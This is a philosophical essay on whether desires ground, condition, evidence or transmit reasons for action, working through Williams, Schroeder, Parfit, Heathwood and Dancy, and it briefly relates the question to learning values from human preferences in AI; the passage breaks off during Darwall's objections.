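# Whether desires supply reasons for action, and what that means for learning values from preferences

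## What does it mean to say that a desire supplies a reason?

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. For example, the fact that the road is icy is a reason to drive slowly, and the fact that a friend is ill is a reason to visit. Much of the disagreement among philosophers about where such reasons come from is about desire. Some hold that all of a person's reasons ultimately come from what that person wants. Others hold that wanting something never supplies a reason, and that reasons come from whatever is good about the things people want. The dispute belongs to ethics and the theory of practical reason, but it also bears on economics, where rationality often means acting on one's desires, and on building AI systems that learn from people's preferences.

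The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004), illustrates the disagreement with a trip to the shop for ice cream. If someone asks Anna why she is making such a trip, she will say that she wants ice cream, and nobody will find the answer strange. But her answer leaves open what counts in favour of going. It may be only that she wants ice cream and going will get it for her. Or perhaps her desire gives her no reason to go, and the reason is that the ice cream will be pleasant to eat.

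Wanting and pleasure usually go together, so people rarely have to choose between these answers in conversation. But in an example Chang borrows from T. M. Scanlon, exercise may be pleasurable even for someone whose friends have to drag her to the gym. The choice also affects how strong Anna's reason is. Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), points out that if reasons come from desires, then on most accounts a stronger desire makes for a stronger reason, whereas if they come from value, their strength depends on how worthwhile the thing is. A fierce craving for mediocre ice cream would therefore give someone a strong reason to eat it if the reason comes from the craving, but a weak one if it comes from the pleasure.

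### Reasons, desires, urges and preferences

In everyday speech, "her reason" can mean either of two things that philosophers distinguish. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acted, whether good or bad. Parfit imagines a hotel guest who falsely believes that the building is on fire and jumps into a canal. The guest has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and the guest has not noticed, there is also a normative reason against jumping, but it cannot motivate the guest. Similarly, if the shop shut an hour ago, Anna's reason for setting out is intelligible, but nothing about ice cream counts in favour of the trip.

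The distinction matters here because "she went because she wanted to" is nearly always true as an explanation, but it does not follow that her wanting to go counted in favour of going. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Chris Heathwood describes an exasperated parent who hits a child for spilling milk. The spilt milk explains why the parent hit the child but does nothing to justify it. The dispute over desires is about normative reasons, and from here on "reason" means that kind.

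A normative reason can also be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but that will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to and may be the stronger one. So the claim that Anna's desire supplies a reason is fairly modest, since she may still have better reason to stay at home.

"Desire" here means wanting in a broad sense that includes wishes, aims and attractions. An urge is narrower, an impulse to act without seeing its object as worth having. Chang counts hunger and thirst as urges, and distinguishes them from desires by whether it makes sense to ask for a reason. It makes sense to ask what reason Anna has to want ice cream, even if she has none, but not what reason she has to be hungry. *Justifying Practical Reasons* defines a preference as assigning more value to one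 option than to another. Someone who dislikes both flavours left in the freezer can prefer one without desiring either, so a preference alone does not show that the person is attracted to its object.

### Four things a desire might do

Anna's desire might be the *ground* of her reason. In that case, the trip has something in its favour because she wants ice cream, and her desire doesn't get its force from anything else. David Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, says that whatever grounds a reason is part of what makes it true that the person has it. Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, distinguishes the ground of a reason from its cause and from anything that merely varies with it. For example, if morality came from God's commands, the commands and the moral facts would always match, but the commands would explain the facts, not the other way round.

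A ground need not appear in the reason as Anna would state it. She might think only "the shop sells ice cream" and put on her coat. In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Mark Schroeder defends the idea that a psychological state such as a desire is always part of why a fact is a reason. Elsewhere he argues that the desire can play this role without being part of the reason itself. Sobel, reviewing Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, has doubts about this second claim. Sobel considers a man who thinks "there is coffee at the Mill" and sets off. The man may simply be leaving out the obvious, as people leave out the oxygen when they say that a spark started a fire. The disagreement makes little difference to the question of source, because Anna's reason gets its force from her desire whether the desire is part of the reason or only explains why the fact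 is a reason.

The desire might instead be a *condition* of the reason. Suppose Anna's reason to go is the pleasure of eating ice cream, but she will get that pleasure only if she is in the mood for it. Scanlon calls such conditions "subjective conditions." He says his reason for eating coffee ice cream depends on its appealing to him, because much of the point of eating ice cream is to enjoy it. A condition can be necessary without being the source of a reason. Chang notes that a person must exist to have a desire, yet nobody would call her existence the source of her reasons. *Desires as additional reasons?* (Attila Tanyi, 2009) mentions two other ways a desire could be a condition. Perhaps a consideration cannot be a reason for someone it doesn't move, or perhaps people need to want a thing to pursue it with any energy.

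A desire might be *evidence* of a reason. Heathwood discusses a customer who is in the mood for chocolate rather than vanilla and orders it. A defender of the value-based view can reply that people have learned what they are likely to enjoy, so wanting the chocolate is a reliable sign of a reason to choose it but does not create that reason. The sign can still mislead if, for example, the shop has changed its supplier and the new ice cream tastes of soap. Anna may then want the chocolate as much as ever, but she won't enjoy it.

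Lastly, the desire might *pass on* a reason from an end to the means. Anna presumably doesn't want to walk down the road for its own sake. On the account that Tanyi examines, whatever makes the ice cream worth eating also favours the walk, and her desire passes that reason on from the eating to the walking without adding to it. If her desire were the ground, the reason to walk would start with the desire, which would have no earlier reason to pass on.

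Imagining that a desire is gone can help show whether it was only evidence of a reason, but not whether it was the reason's ground or a condition for it. Suppose Anna stops wanting ice cream. If her desire was only evidence, she may still enjoy ice cream as much as ever, so she would still have a reason to eat it and would have lost only some evidence of that reason. If her desire was the ground, the reason disappears. The reason also disappears if the desire was a condition, because she wouldn't enjoy the ice cream without the appetite. The ground and condition hypotheses therefore imply that she has a reason in the same cases, and they differ over whether the reason is explained by the desire itself or by the enjoyment it makes possible.

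Enjoyment makes the line harder still to draw, because it may itself contain desire. Heathwood thinks that to enjoy a taste is to have it while wanting to be having it, which would explain how a perfume can smell the same but stop being pleasant. If so, someone who says that the reason comes from the enjoyment and not the wanting seems to be appealing to a desire after all. Heathwood replies that this desire is a future one, which Anna will have while eating, and not the one that sends her to the shop. He also replies that the desire is only a component of the state that supplies the reason. Truth is a component of knowledge, but a reason to gain knowledge is not a reason to make things true. The analogy shows that a part need not supply what the whole supplies, but it leaves open whether the desire helps supply the reason in this case. Sobel thinks that nobody has yet given a plausible account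 of reasons of taste in which desire does not ground those reasons.

### Reasons that only pass through a desire

Hardly anyone denies that Anna's desire can give rise to a reason. She may, for example, be unable to work until she has had her ice cream. Parfit allows that fulfilling a desire may give pleasure, and that leaving it unfulfilled may distress or distract, but he holds that the reason is then the pleasure, the distress or the distraction. Chang gives the example of a haircut. There may be nothing about a haircut to want for itself, but if going without one will keep me from my work, that is a reason to get it. Some writers compare every desire to a nagging itch. On the value-based view, the reason to scratch is that not scratching is unpleasant.

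Getting rid of the desire would deal with reasons of this sort as well as satisfying it would. If a glass of water ended Anna's craving, she would return to her desk, and the distraction would no longer give her a reason to go to the shop.

Chang therefore asks only whether a desire can provide a reason "in virtue of being a desire", and not by some less direct route. This also excludes an argument based on well-being. Suppose that a person's life goes best when she gets what she wants, and that all her reasons come from what makes her life go best. Her reasons would then trace back to her desires, but only through a separate theory of what a good life consists in.

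Many desires do not bother us, even when they go unsatisfied. Anna may want an ice cream, find the shop shut and go home content. She had no distress or distraction to relieve, so if anything gave her a reason to go, it was either something good about the ice cream or the fact that she wanted it.

### Three views

According to the *desire-based view*, all reasons for action come from the agent's desires, or from the desires she would have under better conditions, such as full information. Richard Brandt, Bernard Williams, Michael Smith and Schroeder are its main defenders. Tanyi calls it the Desire-Based Reasons Model; other writers call it internalism, subjectivism or the Humean theory.

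According to the *value-based view*, reasons come from facts about the thing wanted, never from the fact that someone wants it. Parfit, Warren Quinn and Jonathan Dancy hold this view, and Joseph Raz and Scanlon come close but allow exceptions in minor cases. Its defenders can say that enjoyment is good and that different people enjoy different things, so they need not believe that chocolate is objectively a better flavour than vanilla.

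According to the *hybrid view*, some reasons come from desires and others from the value of what is desired. Chang defends this view in the 2004 paper by appealing to "affective desires", which are felt attractions that need not involve any thought of a reason. The 2013 paper explores a different hybrid view, in which the reasons that originate in the agent come from an act of will.

Parfit suggests that such opposed theories can each look obvious to their supporters because most of what people want is in some way worth having, so the theories usually agree that there is a reason to pursue it. They disagree about what that reason is. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. Someone who holds the value-based view can grant that Anna's desire is a condition of her reason, or evidence of it, or passes it on, or gives her a further reason by distracting her. They have to deny only that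 the desire is ever the ground of a reason.

### Why it matters which role a preference plays

Anyone who infers what people value from what they prefer has to assume something about these roles. AI researchers do this constantly, for instance when they fit a reward model (a learned function that scores a system's outputs) to human comparisons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' term "preferentist" for the dominant approach, and lists the claim that preferences adequately represent human values among that approach's core assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with that claim. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports their view that preferences are proxies for values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences closer to evidence than to ground.

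If Anna's desires ground her reasons, a full and accurate record of her desires captures the source of her reasons, and the difficulty is measuring those desires. A theorist who counts only informed desires will still treat her actual choices as a rough guide to them. If her desires are evidence of her reasons, a system could predict every purchase she makes and still be wrong about what she has reason to buy, as it would be on the day the ice cream tastes of soap. If a desire transmits a reason from a further goal, her trip to the shop reveals little by itself, since she might have gone for milk or for the air. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to preference orderings, which rank the options but contain nothing about why the person ranks them that way.

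## Why think that reasons come from desires?

Philosophers who think that reasons come from desires rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that a reason has to be something a person could act on, and what people act on depends on what they care about. The second is that if Anna has more reason to order chocolate and her friend has more reason to order vanilla, the difference seems to come from what each of them likes.

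### The argument from motivation

Bernard Williams gives the best-known version of the argument from motivation in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). He distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false unless the action would serve some motive the person has. On the external interpretation, the claim can be true whatever the person's motives are.

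Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insist that he has a reason to join the army too. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this, so they must mean it in the external sense. Williams thinks such claims are false or confused, and he argues roughly as follows.

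1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and the reason would then be part of a correct explanation of why he enlisted.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what that person intentionally does.
3. So the reason must be able to motivate Owen.
4. It is not enough that something could make him want to enlist, since a rousing speech might do that. He would have to reach the new motive by deliberating correctly.
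5. Deliberation has to start from motives that he already has.
6. So Owen has a reason to enlist only if sound deliberation from his present motives could lead him to want to.

No such route exists in Owen's case, so he has no reason to enlist.

Williams defines "motives" and "deliberation" broadly. A person's motives include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as ordinary desires, and they need not be selfish. Deliberating can mean finding a way to fit two aims into one day, working out what would make for an entertaining evening, or imagining an outcome so vividly that one stops wanting it. It also corrects mistakes. If a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, Williams says that he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. On his view, then, reasons come from something closer to an idealised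 desire than to whatever the person happens to want.

Suppose that someone needs medicine but has no interest in staying healthy, and that this indifference involves no false belief and would survive any amount of deliberation. Williams accepts the uncomfortable result that this person has, in the internal sense, no reason to take the medicine. He adds that we can seldom know all this about anyone. People who insist that the patient has a reason may be assuming that "at some level he must want to be well."

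Even if every step holds, the conclusion gives only a necessary condition for having a reason. The pleasure of eating ice cream could be the source of Anna's reason and still be a reason only for people who could come to care about it. To reach the desire-based view, one has to add that reasons always match motives because reasons come from motives, which may be the simplest explanation of the match.

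Philosophers also disagree about how the argument should go. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* sets out four variants of the standard reading, lists their weaknesses and proposes a different one. Much depends on what "able to motivate" Owen means. If it means that the reason would move him as he is now, step 3 is too strong, because Williams himself allows that people can have reasons they would appreciate only after using more imagination. If it means that the reason would move him if he were fully rational, Owen's family can agree and say that a fully rational Owen would see the importance of family honour, which the actual Owen fails to see.

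### Whether beliefs can do the motivating

A value-based theorist can also question whether the motive has to come first. Chang takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a man empties a sick relative's bedpan. He may have had no independent desire to do it, but he believes it is his duty. That belief either produces a desire or moves him directly, because he is disposed to do what he thinks he has reason to do. The reason could then be a fact about the relative, and the man's belief in it would connect the reason to the action. Chang concludes that the need for reasons to explain actions favours neither view.

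Williams anticipates this reply. He grants that someone who believes he has a reason will usually have a motive to act on it, so if Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would then have a motive. But Williams argues that to believe this is, at least in part, to believe that rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist. Since Owen has no motive from which to deliberate to that conclusion, the belief would be false.

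The case of the man with the bedpan therefore shows that a motive can follow a belief, but not that the belief is true. A value-based theorist will say the belief is true because the relative's need counts in favour of helping, and that noticing this is part of deliberating well, whatever one wanted beforehand. Williams denies that deliberation can reveal such a reason independently of what one already wanted. Yet he says there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. He thinks this vagueness doesn't harm his view, because it only makes it vague which reasons people have. But the more he allows deliberation to do, the less his view differs in practice from his opponents'.

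Ulrike Heuer makes a different objection, that desires suited to explaining action are not suited to justifying it. The argument from motivation seems to assume that only desires, not beliefs, can explain actions. Many defenders of the desire-based view think of a desire as a disposition to do whatever would bring something about, and plausibly some disposition of this kind lies behind every intentional action. But a disposition to act does not seem to justify anything. Heuer borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio within reach, though not in order to hear anything. His disposition explains why he turns the knob but gives him no reason to turn it. Chang compares a state like his to that of a drinks machine, which dispenses a can when someone puts in a dollar.

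A defender can reply that a desire is more than a disposition to act. Perhaps the man wants the radios on only if the thought of their being on pleases him and that pleasure disposes him to switch them on. It is then less odd to say that he has some slight reason to do so, and if the thought doesn't please him, he has only an urge. But the more a desire requires beyond a disposition to act, the less obvious it is that a desire lies behind every action. The man with the bedpan, for example, may take no pleasure in the thought of any of it.

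The defender can also point out that the radio man is not strictly a counterexample, because every reason could need a desire even if some desires supply no reason. That is correct, but the defender then has to say which desires do supply reasons, and cannot say that they are the ones whose objects are worth having.

### Schroeder's formula

In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2010) introduces his theory with two people who are invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes dancing, and Bradley can't stand it. Intuitively, the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Since they differ only in what they like, that difference, or some psychological difference that goes with it, must explain why only Ronnie has the reason. Schroeder's Humean Theory of Reasons is the claim that every reason has the same kind of explanation as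 Ronnie's.

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder offers a formula for what that explanation is. What makes a fact R a reason for person X to do action A is that some outcome p meets two conditions:

- X wants p, and
- R helps to explain why X would promote p by doing A.

In his sense, person X promotes p by doing A if doing A makes p more likely than doing nothing would. In symbols, P(p | X does A) > P(p | X does nothing).

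Suppose Ronnie wants to dance tonight, and there will be dancing at a party. That fact helps explain why going to the party would make him more likely to dance, so it is a reason for him to go. Bradley doesn't want to dance, so the fact is not a reason of this kind for him. If he wants an evening away from dancing, it is a reason for him to stay at home. But if he also wants to see a friend who never misses a dance, it is a reason for him to go, because it helps explain why going would promote that desire. If the host has cancelled the dancing without telling anyone, Ronnie may still set out happily, but he doesn't have this reason to go, because there will be no dancing.

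In each case the reason is R, a fact about the party. The desire only helps explain why R is a reason, so Schroeder calls it a background condition, but it still grounds the reason.

The word "promotes" causes some difficulty. Teleporting to the party would guarantee Ronnie his dance, but it would be strange to say he has a reason to teleport. A defender of the formula therefore has to exclude actions nobody can perform. Williams's version excludes them more easily, because sound deliberation would not lead Ronnie to try.

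Part of the formula's appeal is that it explains reasons using only desires, facts and probabilities. As Heathwood describes the thought behind this sort of reduction, a reason seems to exert a pull on the person who has it, and so does a desire, whereas the bare fact that an action would increase someone's knowledge seems inert. If reasons are just facts about desires, we need not believe in values that exist independently of what anyone wants. Chang objects that value-based theorists can also say that natural facts supply reasons, such as the fact that an experience would be pleasant, and that whichever facts a theorist picks, the question remains why those facts count in favour of anything.

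### How much a reason weighs

The formula determines whether Ronnie has a reason to go to the party, but not how strong that reason is. If he has an exam in the morning, he also has a reason to stay home and sleep, and he has to compare the two to decide what to do. Counting reasons without comparing their strength would help little, because almost any action slightly promotes something that someone wants.

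Schroeder rejects the obvious account of a reason's strength, which he calls Proportionalism. On this account, a reason is stronger the more the person wants something and the better the action promotes it. He rejects it partly because desire-based views seem to imply that people have reasons to do absurd things, which looks less damaging if those reasons weigh very little.

His other motive is morality. Many people think that if an action is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they happen to want. The desire-based view makes this hard to explain. Schroeder lists three conclusions philosophers have drawn. J. L. Mackie held that nothing is really wrong, Gilbert Harman argued that wrongness is relative to the people who have the relevant reasons, and Philippa Foot argued that an action can be wrong without everyone having a reason to avoid it. Schroeder hopes to avoid all three.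 If the weight of a reason doesn't depend on the strength of a desire, then someone with only a faint concern for strangers could still have a weighty reason to help them.

But if the strength of a desire doesn't determine the weight of the reason, something else must. In the book, Schroeder explains a reason's weight by how much weight it is correct to give it when deliberating, and explains that correctness by further reasons. A critic may ask whether desires also explain those further reasons. If they don't, then desires determine which reasons Ronnie has but not what he ought to do. Proportionalism avoids this problem, but it implies that someone who barely cares about strangers has only a very weak reason to help them.

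### Matters of taste

A value-based theorist can instead explain why Ronnie should go and Bradley shouldn't by saying that Ronnie would enjoy it. The argument from taste is meant to show that this explanation also depends on desire.

Parfit (2001) dislikes the touch of velvet, which many people like. He thinks neither side is mistaken, because nothing about the sensation gives anyone a reason to like or dislike it. The same goes for cold showers and the sound of squeaking chalk. But liking or disliking a sensation is what makes it pleasant or unpleasant, and we have a reason to avoid unpleasant sensations. So Parfit has a reason to take his hand off the velvet, although he has no reason to dislike it.

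Likings of this kind look like desires, yet Parfit also holds that desires never supply reasons. Sobel notes that Parfit himself classes likings as desires. In the same passage, after discussing likings, Parfit goes on to "other non-rational desires", such as those involved in thirst. Elsewhere he complains that if reasons come from desires we have no reason to have, they are "built on sand". Sobel replies that likings are such desires, and that in matters of taste they do seem to supply reasons.

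Chang makes a similar point. If someone is touching velvet and likes it, that liking seems to be a reason to go on touching it. Chang argues that the reason need not come from the pleasure of thinking about continuing or the distraction of having to stop. She likes the feeling of rain on her face without thinking about how nice it would be to go on feeling it, and she isn't distracted by missing it when she puts up her umbrella. When Chang raised her objection with Parfit, he agreed that he might have to make an exception for likings. He added that the exception would not extend to desires, because people can like only a sensation they are having now, whereas they can desire things in the future. Chang finds it hard to see why this difference should matter. A liking for the touch of velvet and a desire for it to continue both involve attraction to the sensation, so if the attraction supplies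 a reason in one case, it ought to in the other.

Sobel thinks that any value-based theorist who appeals to pleasure faces the same problem. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, recognisable in the way pins and needles are, then someone could have that feeling and dislike it. It is hard to say what mistake they would be making, or why they would have any reason to seek the feeling. If a sensation is instead pleasant because the person having it wants it for the way it feels, it is easy to see why pleasure gives people reasons, but the explanation depends on desire.

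Scanlon tries to avoid both options. He accepts that an experience is pleasant only if the person wants it while having it, but holds that the wanting changes the experience and that the changed experience supplies the reason. Sobel asks whether the reason also depends on the person liking the changed experience. Suppose that liking coffee ice cream gives its taste a glow. If the reason depends on liking the taste with the glow, then two people could have the same sensation and only the one who liked it would have a reason to eat the ice cream, so the sensation could not be what supplies the reason. If the reason doesn't depend on liking it, people could have reason to seek out a taste that they dislike.

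This is a strong objection to the view that the feel of an experience supplies the reason by itself. It is weaker against the view that the desire is part of the experience, because the two people eating ice cream would then be having different experiences. Scanlon's phrase "complex experiential whole" leaves room for this second view, which Heathwood defends.

### Heathwood's reply

Heathwood agrees with Sobel that enjoyment consists partly in desire. He rejects the view, which Parfit later preferred, that liking makes things pleasant but is not a kind of desire. Nobody can like an experience without being aware of it, but people can have something they want without being aware that they have it. This suggests to Heathwood that liking consists of awareness and something else, most naturally a desire.

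He still denies that this desire supplies Anna's reason, partly because she will have it only later. Excluding future desires may seem arbitrary, but Heathwood answers that the usual arguments for the desire-based view work only for present desires. He uses Parfit's example of a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't start to care however carefully she thought about it. If she gets lung cancer, she will have many strong desires that her illness frustrates. But those desires can't motivate her now, so on Williams's view they give her no reason to stop smoking. A theorist who says they do is saying that she has a reason to stop smoking regardless of what she cares about now, which Williams set out to deny.

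So a defender of the desire-based view can't simply add the argument from taste to the argument from motivation. If the desire that matters is the one Anna will have while she is eating, her reasons need not depend on what could move her today. The defender could reply that Anna also wants, now, to enjoy herself later, and that her reason comes from this present desire. But then someone who didn't care about enjoying herself later would have no reason to choose the flavour she would enjoy.

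Some defenders give up the requirement that reasons be able to motivate, and Heathwood acknowledges that his point does not apply to them. His point also fits some cases better than others. Parfit dislikes the velvet while his hand is on it, so the dislike is already present when he has a reason to move his hand. Heathwood could say that the reason is to prevent the next moment of unpleasantness, but it would be odd if the present dislike had nothing to do with that reason.

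His other reply, that the desire is only one component of enjoyment, does not depend on timing. People have a reason to bring about the combination of tasting and wanting even if they don't want it beforehand. It doesn't matter that the desire for the taste of chocolate is arbitrary, because the reason comes from the combination and not from the desire.

Sobel could answer that the desire must be the source of the reason, since it is all that separates the person who has a reason to touch velvet from the person who doesn't. But in Heathwood's analogy, truth may be all that separates knowledge from a well-supported belief without being the source of the reason to gain knowledge. Still, Heathwood hasn't explained why adding a desire to a neutral sensation should produce something good. A desire-based theorist has the simple explanation that the sensation is worth having because the person wants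 it.

Heathwood extends his reply to welfare. According to the desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood thinks that someone can accept this theory, and hold that people have reason to promote their own welfare, without accepting that desires supply reasons. In his view, what benefits a person is the combination of wanting something and getting it, and she must still want it when she gets it. He borrows an example from Richard Brandt, whose six-year-old son decides that he would like to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If the son has lost interest by then, the ride will do him no good, and anyone planning the birthday can ignore the old wish.

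People also have desires about the past, such as Parfit's wish that Keats had known how great his achievements were. Heathwood allows that it might be good for Parfit if Keats did know, but nothing Parfit does now could affect that, so his wish gives him no reason to act. Desires about what happens after death are harder for Heathwood to explain. A father may want his children to flourish after he dies, but he will no longer have that desire when they do. Heathwood has to say that their flourishing then does not benefit the father, and that any reason the father has to provide for it comes from something other than his own welfare.

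### From taste to everything else

If Sobel is right that desires ground reasons of taste, then the claim that desires never supply reasons is false, but the hybrid view could still be true. Schroeder goes further and claims that every reason, like Ronnie's reason to go to the party, comes from a desire.

Sobel suggests one way to justify that further step. When people taste something, they know exactly what they are liking or disliking, so their desires about it are unusually well informed. Perhaps this is why those desires so obviously seem to have authority. If so, other well-informed desires should have authority too. A defender of the hybrid view can reply that taste is special for another reason, which is that only how the experience strikes the person having it is at stake. To use Heathwood's example, a passer-by could be perfectly well informed about a child drowning in a shallow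 pond and still not care. Sobel's suggestion would then imply that the passer-by has no reason to wade in, unless saving the child would serve something else the passer-by wants.

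## Do desires only pass on the reasons they are based on?

On a desire-based theory, Anna has a reason to eat at a certain restaurant because she wants to. But if asked why she wants to, she may say that the food is good and the place is close. Those facts seem to count in favour of going regardless of what she wants. Some defenders of the value-based view generalise from cases like this, arguing that desires are responses to reasons and so can't be their source. Tanyi's *Reason and Desire* sets out the argument roughly as follows.

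1. People desire things for reasons. Someone who wants something takes its features to give her a reason to pursue it.
2. A desire adds nothing to the reasons for which someone has it.
3. So desires pass on reasons but do not supply any.

People who make this argument accept that urges also exist but hold that they supply no reasons either. On their view, if nothing counted in favour of the meal, Anna's wanting it would give her no reason to phone and book a table.

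### Desires and judgments about reasons

The claim that people desire things for reasons can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a desire comes with a separate judgment, so Anna wants to go to the restaurant only if she also judges that she has reason to go. On the second, the judgment is part of the desire or identical to it. Neither reading has to include the reverse claim that anyone who judges something worthwhile also wants it.

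Tanyi thinks the desire-based view becomes circular on either reading. Schroeder's formula explains reasons in terms of desires. If we have to explain desires in terms of reasons, we need to know what a reason is before we can use the formula.

But if the judgment merely accompanies the desire, there seems to be no circle. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, yet we can explain what a heart is without mentioning kidneys. The formula is circular if the judgment is part of the desire, because it then explains what a reason is using a state that contains a thought about reasons. Even so, the circle may be only in the definitions. A banknote is money partly because people believe it is money, so facts about money depend on attitudes that involve the idea of money. Facts about reasons might depend on desires in a similar way.

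Tanyi also thinks the charge of circularity is not enough to refute the desire-based view, but on different grounds. Even if every desire rests on reasons, a desire might add a further reason of its own. The argument therefore needs its second premise.

### Raz, Scanlon and Gregory on what a desire is

Joseph Raz puts the first premise in terms of value. He says people want things because they believe there is something good about them. If Anna learned that the restaurant's chef had left, we would expect her desire to go there to weaken. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory gives the example of offering someone a spare plane ticket to China. If we ask whether she wants it, she will look for reasons by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather.

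Scanlon once thought that desires obviously give people reasons and that the idea of a desire was clearer than the idea of a reason. He later decided that he had this "almost exactly backward". Copp and Sobel (2002) examine his later account in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*. On this account, a person has a desire in the "directed-attention" sense if her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. Scanlon imagines reading computer advertisements every week and finding that the features of each new model strike him as reasons to buy it, although his considered judgment is that he has no reason to. A desire, on this view, contains an appearance of a reason, which can persist even when the person doesn't believe she has that reason, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

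Copp and Sobel doubt that this is enough for a desire. The man with the advertisements might say that he is compulsively preoccupied with computers but doesn't want one and wishes the thoughts would stop. They also doubt that it is necessary, since a baby can want its mother and a cat can want things, though neither seems to have any idea of a reason. Even adults often phone a friend just because they want to talk, without thinking of a reason. Chang's affective desires raise the further question of whether adults also have desires that rest on no reason at all.

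Gregory goes further than Scanlon and argues that to desire to do something is to *believe* that you have a reason to do it. Suppose a film looks thrilling in the trailer, but the reviews and your friends all say it is terrible. There still appears to be a reason to see it, but you may no longer much want to. Gregory takes this to show that desires follow beliefs about reasons, not appearances of reasons. Scanlon would presumably take the new computer if it were free and no trouble, so he must believe he has some reason to have it. His desire for it is also weak, even if it often comes to mind. Gregory, for example, thinks about a bacon sandwich more often than about avoiding torturing people, but he wants to avoid torturing people far more.

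The obvious objection is that people and animals want things without believing that they have reason to pursue them. Gregory has several replies:

- Hunger can mean a feeling in the abdomen or a desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire.
- A heroin addict who sees little reason to take the drug may have a weak desire that motivates her too strongly, or a compulsion that is not a desire at all.
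- Cats may have a very rudimentary grasp of reasons, or they may have drives and no desires.

These replies make the view easier to defend, but they narrow it. If hunger pangs, compulsions and drives are not desires, showing that desires supply no reasons doesn't show that those other states supply none. Answering a desire-based theorist who had such states in mind would take a separate argument.

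### The man with the radios again

Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he sees might seem to provide that argument, since Quinn holds that the man has no reason to do so. Scanlon concludes from the example that an ordinary desire must include a tendency to see something good in what one wants, which the man lacks.

Quinn doesn't argue for his verdict, but Smithies and Weiss do in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They are concerned with what it is rational for someone to do given the information he has, and they argue that a person has a reason in this sense only if he could rationally come to believe, by reflecting, that he has it. The man with the radios doesn't want to listen to anything and doesn't enjoy turning the knobs. He could discover his disposition to turn them on only by watching his own behaviour, and even then it would not seem to him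 to count in favour of anything. So he has no reason to turn the radios on.

Smithies and Weiss add that he has no desire to turn them on either, but they think he lacks a feeling rather than a judgment. If the thought of a radio playing attracted him, that attraction would give him some reason to switch it on. To establish the first premise from the example, one would have to show that a thought about reasons, rather than a felt attraction, turns a disposition into a desire.

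### Counting the same reason twice

Jonathan Dancy argues that people have reasons for what they desire, and that a desire can pass those reasons on but can't add to them. The usual defence of the claim that desires cannot add reasons is that treating a desire as a further reason would count the same reasons twice.

Suppose the good food gives Anna a reason of weight 5 to go to the restaurant and the short walk gives her a reason of weight 2, for a total of 7. She wants to go only for these reasons. Giving her desire a weight of 3 would raise the total to 10, but it would count the same reasons twice, because the 7 already includes everything that made her want to go. A detective who concludes from the fingerprints and the motive that the butler did it would make the same mistake by counting that conclusion as a third piece of evidence. As Tanyi explains, a desire is an endorsement of the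 reasons it rests on.

Counting the desire could also lead Anna to make a worse choice. Suppose she has just heard of another restaurant, equally close, where the food has a weight of 6. Her reasons to go there total 8, but she has not yet formed a desire to go. If her desire for the first restaurant added 3, its total would be 10, and she would have more reason to go there even though its food is worse and the two are otherwise alike. If she then came to want the second as well, its total would rise to 11, and she would have more reason to go to the second, although neither restaurant had changed.

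Dancy treats desires that are too strong in the same way. If the meal is worth 7 but Anna is as eager to go as someone with reasons totalling 9, her extra eagerness corresponds to no reason and gives her none. It also doesn't strengthen her reason to phone for a table, which depends only on how much the meal is worth and how much the call would help her get it.

However, a defender of the desire-based view can agree that the total is 7. On that view, the 5 and the 2 come from more basic desires, to eat well and to avoid a long walk, and adding the desire to go to this restaurant would count those desires twice. The arithmetic shows that a derived desire adds nothing to its source, but not whether that source is another desire or a value.

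A hybrid theorist can add that Anna just feels like going, and that this attraction has a weight of 1. The total would then be 8, with nothing counted twice because the attraction doesn't come from the food or the distance. Ruling this out requires assuming that Anna's desire is only an endorsement of her other reasons, so the second premise is only as secure as the first. An attraction with so little weight would matter most when the other reasons balance.

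### Darwall's objections

In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) agrees with Dancy that people generally desire things for reasons, and that not all reasons come from desires. But he thinks the fact that someone wants something can sometimes itself be a reason.

Darwall sets aside cases where people have forgotten their reasons. Anna might want to avoid a restaurant but not remember why. She could sensibly take her reluctance as a sign that she once had a good reason, just as people trust beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten. Darwall accepts that in such cases the desire is only evidence of a reason.

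His objection begins with moral convictions. A woman in the first weeks of pregnancy believes that abortion is tantamount to murder, but she faces serious hardship and is tempted to have one. She asks a friend for advice, and the friend, who thinks abortion is permissible at this stage, says so. The woman remains convinced that it is wrong. Darwall thinks the friend could then reasonably tell her not to do it if she really feels that way. Her conviction would give her a reason not to, even if it were mistaken, because her integrity is at stake. Factual beliefs are different, since believing that a bridge is safe is no reason to think it is.

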